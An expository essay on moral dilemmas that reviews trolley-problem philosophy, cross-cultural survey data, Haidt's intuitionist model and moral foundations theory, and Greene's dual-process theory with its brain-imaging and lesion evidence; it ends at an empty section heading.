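# Moral dilemmas and value conflict: Greene, Haidt and the consistency of human moral judgement

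## Trolley cases and the puzzle they pose

A moral dilemma is a situation in which a person has moral reasons to take each of two actions but cannot take both. Philosophers have long invented dilemmas to test ethical principles. Psychologists now use the same stories in experiments. They present a case to many people, change a detail, and see whether the answers change. In the best-known example, most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but far fewer would push a man into its path to save the five.

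Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist at Harvard, attributes the gap to two mental processes, one automatic and emotional, the other deliberate. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues more generally that quick intuitions produce most moral judgements and that reasoning comes afterwards. Other researchers attribute the same answers to unspoken rules, learned values or a steady weighing of considerations.

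### The two cases

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. The bystander is too light to stop the trolley himself, but the large man is heavy enough. If the bystander pushes him off, the man dies and the five live. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person or a few would save more people.

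Trolley cases originated in a paper on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot was examining a principle from Catholic ethics, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes bring about, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that he may not aim at. She compared two men. One drives a runaway tram and can only steer it from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. The other is a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages, and he can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet Foot thought that we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one workman, while most of us are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

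The doctrine of double effect distinguishes the two cases because the judge needs his victim to die, while the driver has no use for the workman's death. If the workman clung to the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not climb down and kill him. Foot nevertheless preferred to explain the difference by arguing that our negative duties not to injure people are generally stricter than our positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge must choose between injuring one man and failing to help five. Foot concluded that it is therefore "not inconsistent" to approve of the driver and condemn the judge.

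Foot's paper does not include the footbridge case. Lillehammer, in his edited collection *The Trolley Problem*, credits it to Judith Jarvis Thomson, in a 1976 article that also gave the trolley problem its name. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged Foot's answer by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. Because the bystander is not driving the trolley, he only lets five people die if he does nothing, but he kills one if he pulls the lever. A rule that killing one is worse than letting five die would forbid him to pull it, yet Thomson thought that he may. Everybody to whom she described the footbridge case told her that pushing the man was not permissible. But the man who pulls the lever and the man who pushes both kill one person to save five whom they would otherwise let die, so the distinction between killing and letting die cannot explain any moral difference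 between them.

### How many people accept the harm

Thomson's acquaintances were not a representative sample of humanity. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, with at least 200 people from each country. Every visitor saw the switch and footbridge cases and a third case, in random order, and said what a man in blue should do in each. Averaged over the countries, 81 per cent chose to divert the trolley in the switch case and 51 per cent chose to push in the footbridge case.

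The third case, the loop, is one of Thomson's variants. The side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. In this case, 72 per cent would divert it.

Slightly more than half of this sample would push in the footbridge case, although the usual summary is that most people refuse. The visitors chose to take part, and they were not typical of their countries. Among the roughly 20,000 who also filled in a questionnaire, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32 and 73 per cent had a college education. Awad and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people born after 1990 accepted the harm in footbridge-type cases about 45 to 60 per cent of the time. So acceptance probably depends a good deal on who answers.

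The order of the three cases is more robust. In all 42 countries, people accepted the harm most often in the switch case, less often in the loop and least often on the footbridge. Awad and colleagues conclude that basic features of human thinking explain this order more than local norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) argues that they offer no evidence for this step. The objection is fair, since a norm shared by every culture could also produce the same order. How often people accepted the harm varied widely between countries, especially within Asia. Acceptance was higher in countries where people can easily leave old friends and find new ones, perhaps because being willing to sacrifice someone makes a person look untrustworthy, which matters more where friends are hard to replace.

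Because each visitor answered every case, the averages also limit how many people could have judged the two cases differently. If 81 in 100 would pull the lever and only 51 would push, at least 30 must have accepted the first and refused the second. At most 49 can have done so, because only 49 refused to push. Between 30 and 49 per cent of these people therefore showed the pattern that makes the trolley problem famous, which is enough to need explaining but far from everyone.

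People's answers to trolley cases depend partly on personal force, the use of one's own muscles against the victim. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested its effect in 45 countries by asking people to rate the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). When the story required personal force, ratings of the trolley cases fell by 0.59 points in their Western group of countries, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern. These figures exclude about four fifths of the 27,502 participants, many of whom already knew dilemmas of this type. The effect remained when the researchers included the participants who knew such dilemmas.

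### Two ethical theories and two labels

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. The agent's intentions and methods matter only through their effects. If the five deaths and the one are all that is at stake, a utilitarian should both pull the lever and push.

Deontological theories hold that some actions are wrong because of the kind of action they are, even when they would lead to better results. Deontologists appeal to duties and rights, and often to Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Pushing the man seems clearly to violate that principle. The switch case is less clear, and deontologists can reach different conclusions about it depending on which principle they apply.

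Psychologists use the names of moral theories to label answers. They usually call an answer utilitarian when someone accepts the harm that saves more people, and deontological when someone refuses it. Bago and colleagues say that an answer consistent with utilitarianism does not show that the person gave it out of utilitarian principles, and that the same goes for deontological answers. Foot and Thomson, who invented the trolley cases, illustrate this. Foot thought the driver should steer toward the one man, and Thomson in 1985 thought the bystander may turn the trolley, so an experimenter would have labelled both answers utilitarian. Yet Foot wrote her paper partly to show that the size of the evil need not always be our guide, and Thomson's solution rests on the idea that rights override gains in welfare.

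Refusals are no easier to interpret. Someone may decline to push because they think killing is wrong, or because they doubt that a body would stop a trolley. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue that researchers can infer a person's reasoning from their answer only by assuming that people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, that each kind always leads to its own answer, and that nobody makes a mistake in applying it. If half of a group would pull the lever, the group might be evenly split between utilitarian and deontological reasoning, or everyone might be guessing. Quinlan and Cohen, who are critics of Greene, grant that he and his allies describe the theory itself with more nuance than this, but their point about labelling answers as utilitarian or deontological holds whether or not Greene is right.

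### The older view: reasoning that matures in stages

Guglielmo's (2015) review of psychological theories, *Moral judgment as information processing*, separates the question of what information people respond to, such as whether an agent meant to cause harm, from the question of what mental process turns that information into a verdict. Answering one does not settle the other. For example, we can know that personal force makes a sacrifice seem less acceptable without knowing whether emotion, reasoning or something else produces this effect.

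For much of the twentieth century, the leading view was that people reach moral judgements by reasoning. In a 1932 book, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described telling children about one boy who breaks fifteen cups by accident and another who breaks a single cup while trying to get at some jam. Younger children tended to think the first boy was naughtier because he did more damage, while older children considered what each boy was trying to do. Piaget concluded that moral thinking develops along with the rest of a child's thinking, and that children learn much of it by working out rules with other children.

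Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended this idea into adulthood from the late 1950s. His best-known dilemma concerns a man named Heinz, whose wife is dying and who cannot afford the drug that might save her. Should he steal it? Kohlberg did not much care whether people said yes or no. He scored the reasons they gave, and sorted them into six stages on three levels:

- At the preconventional level, people appeal to punishment (Heinz will go to prison) and then to self-interest and fair exchange.
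- At the conventional level, they appeal to what a good husband would do and then to the need for law and order.
- At the postconventional level, they appeal to rights and agreements that a society could justify to its members, and finally to universal principles of justice.

Kohlberg held that people pass through the stages in this order without skipping any, and that many adults never reach the last ones. On his account, reasoning produces moral judgement. Someone who approves of pulling the lever but condemns the push should therefore have a principle that covers both cases, and a more mature thinker should have a better one. Haidt and Greene both reacted against this view. Haidt argues that judgement mostly comes before reasoning, while Greene attributes some judgements to reasoning and others to emotion.

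### Conflict, disagreement, instability and inconsistency

People who hear about the trolley results often say that human values are contradictory. This claim can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

- Value conflict is a situation in which two things a person values cannot both be fully satisfied: the bystander wants to save the five and also wants not to kill anyone.
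- Disagreement is a difference between people: one philosopher says to throw the switch and another says to leave it alone.
- Instability is a person's giving different answers to the same case on different occasions: Thomson thought in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley, and, as Lillehammer notes, she later denied it.
- Inconsistency is a set of judgements that cannot all be right together: a person approves of pulling the lever with the left hand and condemns pulling it with the right, when nothing else has changed.

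A moral conflict need not involve a mistake. Foot describes doctors who have one dose of a scarce drug. One patient needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. The doctors treat the five and regret letting the one die, with good reason, because the life they could not save still mattered. Thomson says something similar about the discomfort some people feel at turning the trolley. On her 1985 view, the bystander wrongs the one workman but is permitted to do so.

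Surveys of groups are good evidence that people disagree, but poor evidence that individuals' judgements are unstable. PhilPeople's *Trolley problem*, a page of results from a 2020 survey of philosophers, shows that 63 per cent accepted or leaned towards switching and 13 per cent towards not switching. Many of the rest were undecided or found fault with the question. In the page's comparison with 2009, support for switching fell from 68 to 66 per cent, while opposition rose from 8 to 12. These totals don't show how many philosophers changed their minds, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

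The remaining charge, inconsistency, is the most serious and the hardest to prove. Someone who approves of pulling the lever but not of pushing the man has judged two different acts differently. These judgements contradict each other only if we add the premise that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally. That premise is a moral claim that has to be argued for, and counting people's answers cannot establish it.

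A utilitarian will judge the footbridge and side-track cases alike, because the same number of people live and die in both. A defender of double effect will not, because the man on the footbridge dies as the means of saving the five, while the workman on the side track dies as a side effect. Thomson instead distinguished the cases by whether the act itself infringes someone's rights. On her view, turning a trolley onto a side track does not in itself wrong anybody, and if it somehow missed the workman, he would have no complaint. Shoving a man or toppling him off a bridge infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. She thought that making him fall by wobbling the handrail he leans on would be no more permissible than shoving him. If she is right, anyone who condemns the shove but accepts wobbling the handrail is being inconsistent.

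The loop case shows that the same answers can be judged a mistake or a sound response, depending on the added premise. Support for diverting the trolley drops by nine percentage points when the side track curves back, so at least nine in a hundred people, on average, approved of the plain switch and rejected the loop. Thomson held that an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference, so on her view those people made a mistake. A believer in double effect will say they noticed an important difference, because the one person's body is now needed to stop the trolley.

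Several combinations of answers can therefore be consistent. A utilitarian accepts both harms. Thomson, who in her later work denied that the bystander may turn the trolley, can refuse both. A person who accepts one harm and refuses the other is also consistent if the two answers rest on a relevant difference between the cases, whether or not the person can say what it is.

People's answers might come from a single system of values, complicated enough to treat pulling a lever and pushing a person differently for good reason. They might come from several systems in the same person, each internally consistent, with the details of the case deciding which one prevails. Or they might come from no system at all and be only reactions that shift with how someone tells the story. The shares of people who pull and push are compatible with all three possibilities, so the question is whether any other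 evidence can tell us which is right.

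## Haidt: intuition first, reasoning afterwards

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed that people usually reach a moral verdict first and find reasons for it afterwards, whereas Kohlberg had assumed that the reasons people gave had produced the verdict. On Haidt's social intuitionist model, a person hears about an act, feels at once that it is wrong, and looks for reasons only when somebody asks for them. He then reasons like a lawyer building a case for a client, although he feels he is judging impartially.

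The model distinguishes moral intuition from moral reasoning. A moral intuition is a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is conscious, effortful thinking that uses information about people to reach a moral judgement. Haidt counts both as kinds of thinking, so he does not mean the distinction as one between emotion and thought. He describes how people make moral judgements and leaves open how they ought to make them.

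### The six links

Haidt illustrates everyday moral talk with a man, Robert, who has mistreated a friend of yours. Suppose the friend is Anna, Robert promised to help her move house but never turned up, and she tells Ben. Haidt's model has six links, all of which can operate in what happens next.

1. Intuitive judgement: Anna realises that Robert isn't coming and feels at once that he has behaved badly. She does not derive this from a principle about promises.
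2. Post hoc reasoning: she then searches for arguments on her side. He gave his word, he could have phoned, and he has done this before.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she puts these arguments to Ben. If they work, they do so by triggering a new intuition in him, as when he pictures her alone on the pavement with her boxes and gets angry too.
4. Social persuasion: Ben may not need the arguments. He likes Anna, and the mere fact that she condemns Robert inclines him to do the same.
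5. Reasoned judgement: Ben might reason his way to a verdict that goes against his feelings, for example that one broken promise is a small matter. If the feeling was strong, it usually persists underneath.
6. Private reflection: thinking it over alone, Ben imagines Robert's day from Robert's side and feels some sympathy. He now has two intuitions, and either follows the stronger or uses a rule to choose between them.

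Haidt thinks the last two links, reasoned judgement and private reflection, are rare. He expects people to override an intuition with logic mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare, and he suspects that only philosophers do it often.

If Ben is also Robert's friend, he will argue back, and the two will take turns going through the first three links. They will probably converge if one of them started without a strong feeling. Two people who start with strong, opposite feelings, as in many arguments about abortion, may end up further apart.

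Reasoning has a large role in Haidt's model, which readers who remember only that it comes second tend to miss. Four of the six links involve reasoning, and three of those can change somebody's judgement. Most of these changes happen between people. Haidt cites Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which used metaphors and images to make white Americans feel that segregation was unjust. Pérez Zafrilla (2022), in *The Emotional Dog Was a Glauconian Canine*, argues that critics concentrated on the first part of Haidt's paper, about individual minds, and overlooked the later part, which treats morality as something groups use to cooperate. A tendency to side with friends is not a malfunction in a creature that depends on its group. Haidt thinks it would be strange if moral judgement had evolved for accuracy alone, regardless of the disadvantages of siding with one's enemies.

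### Four reasons to doubt that reasoning causes judgement

Much of Haidt's evidence comes from research on other kinds of judgement, so he offers the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

His first reason is that people evaluate almost everything quickly and automatically. After watching somebody for as little as five seconds, they form nearly the same impression as they would after much longer. He suggests that psychologists missed this in moral judgement partly because of how they interviewed people. An interview in which a stranger challenges every answer about Heinz and the drug draws out far more reasoning than a chat about Robert.

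The second is that people reason with a motive. They want to agree with their friends and protect the beliefs that define them. In one experiment that Haidt cites, students with strong opinions on the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the research that supported their view and criticized the rest.

The third reason is that people invent explanations without knowing it. Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave volunteers electric shocks, after giving some of them a dummy pill and telling them it would cause the same symptoms as a shock. Those volunteers put up with four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had thought of this. The rest gave other explanations, and one wondered whether building radios as a boy had got him used to shocks.

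Haidt thinks that moral explanations often have the same origin, and he uses this idea to criticize Kohlberg. When a young child said that an act was wrong "because she'll get punished", Kohlberg scored the answer as reasoning at the lowest stage. But young children also say that hitting is wrong when nobody punishes it. So the child who mentions punishment is probably repeating a reason that adults give rather than reporting how she reached her verdict.

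Finally, moral behaviour follows emotion more closely than it follows skill at moral reasoning. Psychopaths know the rules and understand the harm they do, but do not care about it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the bridge of the nose, keep their knowledge of moral rules but lose much of their emotional response, and they make disastrous decisions in their own lives. This is the weakest of the four as an argument about judgement, because it concerns behaviour. Haidt also reports that these patients handle hypothetical moral dilemmas normally, which is awkward for a theory that feeling produces moral judgement.

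### How much do people reason in private?

In *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, Pizarro and Bloom (2003) accept that moral intuitions are fast and automatic but argue that earlier reasoning shapes them. A teacher who is angry with a student for missing an exam becomes sympathetic on learning of a death in the student's family. People also choose what to expose themselves to. Students who chose to take a course on racism with an African American professor later showed less automatic bias against African Americans.

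They also argue that people outside the laboratory agonise over moral questions that gut reactions don't settle, such as how much to give to charity or how to balance work against family. Some children insist on becoming vegetarians in families that eat meat, which is hard to explain as conformity.

Pizarro and Bloom grant that Haidt's model allows for all this, so they disagree with him about how often it happens and how much it matters. Haidt keeps to his position in later articles. In *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum* (2004), he rejects two other critics' charge that his model has no role for reasoning, but accepts that the scope of moral reasoning can fairly be disputed. In *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010), he replies to the psychologist Darcia Narvaez, maintaining that intuition and reasoning are far from equal partners because everyday reasoning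 is so weak.

Pizarro and Bloom had already given the best answer to this in a footnote. Someone who has once thought hard about stem cell research may respond to the subject automatically ever after. Nearly all her judgements about it would then count as intuitive, even though she originally settled the matter by reasoning. Evidence that most moral judgements are quick therefore cannot show that reasoning matters little. The exam story also suggests that part of the dispute is about words. Haidt can cite it as support because news of the death triggers a new intuition, and a rationalist can do the same because a death in the family is a good reason to miss an exam.

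Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, used research on stereotypes to try to show both effects experimentally. She first argued that deliberate thinking can interrupt the link from intuition to judgement. In one study, researchers primed people with words for good or bad character traits and then asked for their impression of a stranger. The words influenced the impressions of most groups, but not those of people who wanted to be accurate and had their full attention free, so resisting the effect seems to take deliberate effort.

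Second, deliberate control can become a habit. In another study, low-prejudice people rated racist jokes. Those who admitted that their reactions fell short of their own standards liked the jokes more when a second task distracted them. Those who reported no such gap disliked the jokes just as much when distracted, which fits the idea that their standard had become automatic. But forming first impressions and rating jokes differ from judging moral dilemmas, and Fine leaves open how often such control operates in everyday moral judgement.

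In any case, Levy (2006) doubts that this secures a role for reason in moral judgement. If people train their quick judgements to match their considered ones, Haidt can question the origin of the considered ones in the same way. Levy instead looks for rationality in the community, where debate produces moral knowledge and individuals learn it from each other. This is close to the social half of Haidt's own model, but more hopeful about what argument achieves.

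### Moral foundations theory

Haidt explains why people have the moral intuitions they do by comparing moral development to learning a language. Babies can distinguish hundreds of speech sounds, but they lose the ability to hear contrasts that their language does not use. He thinks children are likewise born ready for more kinds of moral intuition than any one culture develops. A culture that cultivated all of them would risk paralysis, because every action would set off several conflicting intuitions.

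Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, began to turn this idea into what became moral foundations theory. In its standard form, the theory holds that people everywhere have at least five sets of intuitions:

- care, about suffering and protecting the vulnerable
- fairness, about justice and returning favours
- loyalty to one's group
- authority, about obedience and respect for tradition
- purity, about keeping body and spirit clean

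In an interview with Edmonds and Warburton in *Big Ideas in Social Science*, Haidt said he looked for patterns that recur across cultures and that evolution could explain. Mammals care for their young, for instance. He considered his list of moral foundations open and named liberty and ownership as possible additions.

The usual measure is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items, six for each foundation. People rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether somebody suffered, are when they decide whether something is wrong, and how far they agree with a set of moral statements. Liberals typically score higher on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives score about equally on all five. Haidt first applied the idea to American politics in a 2004 talk to local Democrats, when he told them that they were losing elections because they neglected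 values that most Americans hold. In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, tested in 19 nations, which measures six foundations because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute).

Critics object that the number of foundations is not well established. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, by Ahluwalia-McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024), cites some studies in which two factors describe the answers adequately, and others that treat some foundations as aspects of political attitudes such as authoritarianism. Their own survey of 700 people in Britain gives the second view some support, since purity scores correlated at 0.69 with authoritarianism. The questionnaire's care and fairness items can also correlate weakly within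 each set. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement among the items, care scored only 0.38 in a sample of 75 students and 0.62 in the larger survey.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein make a more radical objection. They hold that all moral judgement depends on perceived harm, and that people condemn an act to the extent that they see somebody hurting a vulnerable victim. Loyalty and purity would then be names for different ways of seeing harm. Haidt can point to his early research in Brazil and the United States, in which people condemned acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag while mostly agreeing that nobody was hurt. How much the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. Gray answers that perceived harm is what matters, and that people can still perceive harm when they are told there was none. This is a reasonable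 point about how people read stories, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers can measure perceived harm separately from condemnation.

### Choosing one foundation over another

The questionnaire lets people rate every value highly, but Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues made people choose between values. On each of 160 trials, a person saw two short phrases and decided as fast as possible which was better or worse, for example whether it is worse to be cruel or promiscuous. In the survey of 700 people, participants chose care in 75 per cent of the trials that included it, fairness in 50 per cent, and loyalty, authority and purity in 40 to 43 per cent each.

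These choices matched the questionnaire only moderately. The average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.47, which means a person would put any two foundations in the same order on both measures roughly three times out of four. In two smaller samples of students, counting tones during the task or drinking a measured dose of alcohol beforehand did not detectably weaken the match. This suggests the choices did not need much deliberation, though many of the students counting tones miscounted and nobody measured the drinkers' blood alcohol.

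The response times are more informative about value conflict. People chose fastest when they valued one foundation much more than the other, and slowed down when the two were close. They also tended to decide faster between two foundations near the top of their ranking than between two equally far apart near the bottom. So people can choose quickly between two values they cherish, provided they cherish one more.

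Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues take these patterns as support for several distinct foundations. The patterns fit that view, but they would also fit Gray's if cruelty looks more harmful than promiscuity and people decide faster when the difference in harm is larger. The task does show that people can rank these considerations against each other quickly and in a fairly orderly way, which the theory does not strictly require.

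### What the model predicts about inconsistency

In Haidt's model, a person has several sources of moral judgement and no automatic procedure for reconciling them. The model suggests that in the trolley cases, the thought of pushing a man triggers one intuition, the thought of five deaths triggers another, and the details of the story determine which is stronger. Someone who approves of pulling the switch can then explain that five lives are worth more than one, and if she objects to pushing the man off the footbridge, she can explain that killing is wrong. Each reason supports her verdict in one case but conflicts with her verdict in the other. Because she found each reason only after reaching the verdict, she has had no occasion to notice the conflict.

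The desire for consistency may not help much. People dislike contradicting themselves, but Haidt cites research in which they stop thinking as soon as they have a coherent story. He describes the same thing happening when intuitions openly conflict. Abortion may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus, and right when they think about the woman. They build a case for each side in turn and stop when one feels right. The side they choose could depend on where their attention happened to go.

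The remedy is mostly to talk with other people. A friend who asks why killing was acceptable in the switch case prompts the reasoner to compare the two cases, which the reasoner is unlikely to do alone. Haidt therefore advises talking to wise, open-minded people, who will trigger conflicting intuitions and so lead to a more balanced judgement.

The two trolley verdicts may still be consistent, if they reflect a morally relevant difference between the cases. But Haidt's model predicts that the reasons people give will be a poor guide to whether their verdicts are consistent, so researchers have to check by comparing verdicts across many cases.

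## Greene: automatic emotion and controlled reasoning

Haidt's model allows many intuitions to conflict but does not predict which will prevail in a particular case. In Greene's more specific dual-process theory, deontological answers to sacrificial dilemmas come mainly from automatic emotional responses, and utilitarian answers come mainly from controlled reasoning about costs and benefits. Automatic processes, such as recognising a friend's face, are fast, effortless and involuntary, while controlled processes, such as long division, are slow, effortful and voluntary.

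### The footbridge case step by step

In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) explain the usual refusal to push as the outcome of a competition:

1. A person learns that he could save five people by pushing a large man off the bridge.
2. The thought of pushing triggers a strong negative emotion. It works like an alarm bell, in that it simply tells him not to do it.
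3. He can also work out that five lives are worth more than one, which favours pushing.
4. The two responses conflict. In most people the alarm prevails and they refuse. Anyone who approves of pushing has to override the alarm, which takes effort.

The numbers are the same in the switch case, so the calculation again supports acting. But the thought of pulling a lever causes much less alarm, so people usually follow the calculation. They can therefore answer the two cases differently without a principle that separates them.

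In a joint review of the evidence, Greene and Haidt (2002) give Greene's first explanation of why pushing someone causes more alarm than pulling a lever, which is that the push is a "personal" violation. A violation is personal if it is likely to cause serious bodily harm, the victim is a particular person, and the harm does not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. They shorten this to "me hurt you". Pushing meets all three conditions. Pulling the lever fails the last one because the trolley was already going to kill people and the bystander only redirects it, which they describe as editing the harm rather than authoring it.

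Greene and Haidt add an evolutionary explanation, that humans may have inherited their emotional responses to violence from primate ancestors. A chimpanzee can understand an assault but not tax evasion. This is the most speculative part of the theory, and the rest does not depend on it. People could equally have learned to recoil from pushing someone, as some later versions of the theory propose.

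### Two brain-imaging studies

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) tested the idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses changes in blood flow to show where the brain is more active. They ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates. Each participant read 60 dilemmas in the scanner and judged whether a proposed action was appropriate.

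Some of the dilemmas were not moral at all, such as whether to travel by bus or train. The personal moral dilemmas included the footbridge case, stealing one person's organs to save five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included the switch case, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy that would cause more deaths than its alternatives.

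In both experiments, the personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in three areas that earlier research had linked to emotion: the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. They produced less activity in parts of the parietal lobes that people use for working memory, or holding information in mind while using it. A working-memory area in the right frontal lobe showed the same drop in the first experiment but not in the second. In most of these areas, the impersonal moral dilemmas produced about as much activity as the questions about buses and coupons.

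The second experiment also measured response times. Participants took longer to approve of a personal violation than to condemn one, while for the other dilemmas the two answers took about equally long. Greene and colleagues compared this to the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in green, because they read the word automatically and this interferes with naming the colour. Likewise, they argued, someone who approves of the push must first overcome an automatic emotional response.

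People might also hesitate before giving any unpopular answer, so the researchers added dilemmas in which the popular answer was the emotionally difficult one. In the crying baby dilemma, a parent is hiding with other villagers in a house that enemy soldiers are searching, and can keep the group from being found only by smothering the baby. Most participants approved of smothering the baby, but approvals in such dilemmas still took longer than refusals in dilemmas like the footbridge.

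Neither result is as clear as it first seemed. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and disputed what they showed. Greene replied in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that the theory had by then gained much other support. He has also changed his reading of the scans. The areas that responded to personal dilemmas belong mostly to what neuroscientists now call the default mode network, which people use when they remember or imagine things not in front of them. So the extra activity may show that participants were vividly picturing the push, rather than being upset by it.

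Picturing the push may help trigger the emotional response to it. In experiments that Elinor Amit and Greene published in 2012, people who tend to think in images gave fewer utilitarian answers to difficult personal dilemmas, and disrupting people's visual imagery led them to give more of them.

The 2001 study compared types of dilemma. In the follow-up, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) compared the answers people gave to difficult personal dilemmas like the crying baby, which divides people fairly evenly. If nearly everybody feels alarm at smothering the baby but half approve of it anyway, the brains of those who approve should show signs of conflict and control.

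The scans matched both predictions. The anterior cingulate cortex, which becomes more active when a person is drawn towards two incompatible responses, was more active during difficult personal dilemmas than during easy ones, such as whether to kill a boss everybody dislikes. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which people need to override impulses, was more active when participants gave the utilitarian answer than when they rejected it.

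This was a more direct test than the first because it linked brain activity to the answer itself. But as Cushman and colleagues point out, activity that accompanies an answer may not cause it. To find causes, researchers had to change the emotion or the reasoning and see whether the answers changed.

Greene and others tried to hinder the reasoning by giving people a second task, but critics dispute the results. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tried to change the emotion instead. They showed some people a comedy sketch from *Saturday Night Live* and others a neutral film, and those who saw the comedy were more willing to approve of pushing the man. In drug studies, people gave more deontological answers after a dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that makes people more emotionally reactive in the short term, and fewer after lorazepam, which reduces anxiety.

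### Patients with brain damage

For technical reasons, the scanner used in the 2001 study could not produce usable images of the orbitofrontal cortex, the area above the eyes that overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Some researchers already thought that moral judgement depended on this area.

Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) first gave trolley cases to patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that blunts emotion early on. Most approved of pushing the man as well as pulling the lever. But the disease damages several brain areas at once, so the study did not show which one was responsible.

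Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) then tested six people with damage largely confined to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. The damage had occurred in adulthood, and their general intellectual abilities were intact. They answered the impersonal dilemmas from Greene's studies much as other people do, but on the personal ones they were significantly more likely to approve of a harm that would help a greater number. Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second group of patients that year. In these studies, patients gave up to five times as many utilitarian answers to the difficult dilemmas as people without the damage.

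In later studies, patients with this damage were also more willing to sacrifice a relative, such as a sister, to save five strangers. They showed unusually weak physical signs of arousal when they gave utilitarian answers.

These results help resolve a difficulty for Haidt, who had reported that such patients handle hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. They do handle most dilemmas normally, except when a strong feeling opposes a strong argument, and the earlier tests probably included few such cases.

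Koenigs and colleagues also used easy personal dilemmas, on which every healthy participant gave the same answer. In one, a mother considers throwing her baby in a dumpster to avoid the cost of raising it. The patients condemned this, as everyone else did. Cushman and colleagues doubt that remaining emotion explains this, since the patients react abnormally even to very disturbing material. They think the patients more likely reasoned their way to the verdict, either from a rule against harming others for selfish gain or from the same weighing of good and bad consequences that they used elsewhere.

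A few of the easy dilemmas fit the theory less well. They involved harming one person to save others by means such as child prostitution or cannibalism. Someone who only counted lives would approve, but the patients tended to reject these actions too, apparently by applying well-known rules. Cushman and colleagues therefore accept that controlled reasoning can lead to deontological answers.

They cite similar evidence from healthy people. Many can state the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and those who can had followed it more closely in their earlier judgements. So emotion tends to go with deontological answers and reasoning with utilitarian ones, but there are known exceptions.

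Six patients is a small group, but the lesion studies are still the best evidence for Greene's theory because they show what happens when a person lacks the normal emotional response. However, Cornelia McCormick and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes, gave fewer utilitarian answers than usual. If vivid imagery triggers the emotional response, one would expect these patients to give more.

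### Personal force

Greene and colleagues called their distinction between personal and impersonal harm a "first cut". It combined several features, any of which might have mattered. In the footbridge case, unlike the switch case, the agent touches the victim, stands close to him, and moves him by muscular effort.

In *Pushing moral buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and others separated these features by changing how the man falls. Depending on the version, the bystander pushes him by hand, pushes him with a pole, or opens a trapdoor using a switch that is either beside the man or at a distance. People objected to the pole about as much as to the hands, and were more willing to accept the trapdoor whether or not the bystander was nearby. Personal force was therefore the important feature, while touching the man and standing next to him mattered little.

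They then varied intention, meaning whether the victim's death was a means of saving the five or only a side effect. In one scenario, a bystander running along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch knocks a man over the edge because there is no room to pass. The bystander uses personal force, but the man's fall does not help save the five. People found this much more acceptable than the ordinary push. In these experiments, personal force made a sacrifice less acceptable only when the victim's death was the means of saving the others.

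Bago and colleagues found the effect of personal force in all three of their groups of countries. They also tested whether personal force interacts with intention, and found clear evidence of this only in the Western group. In the other two groups, the evidence depended on which participants they excluded, and they called the result inconclusive.

The alarm therefore seems to respond to personal force in many cultures, while its sensitivity to intention may be less widespread. Few people would defend the view that killing with one's own muscles is worse than killing with a trapdoor, but many philosophers defend the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. The alarm may therefore be responding to something morally important as well as something trivial.

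### Alarm bells and currencies

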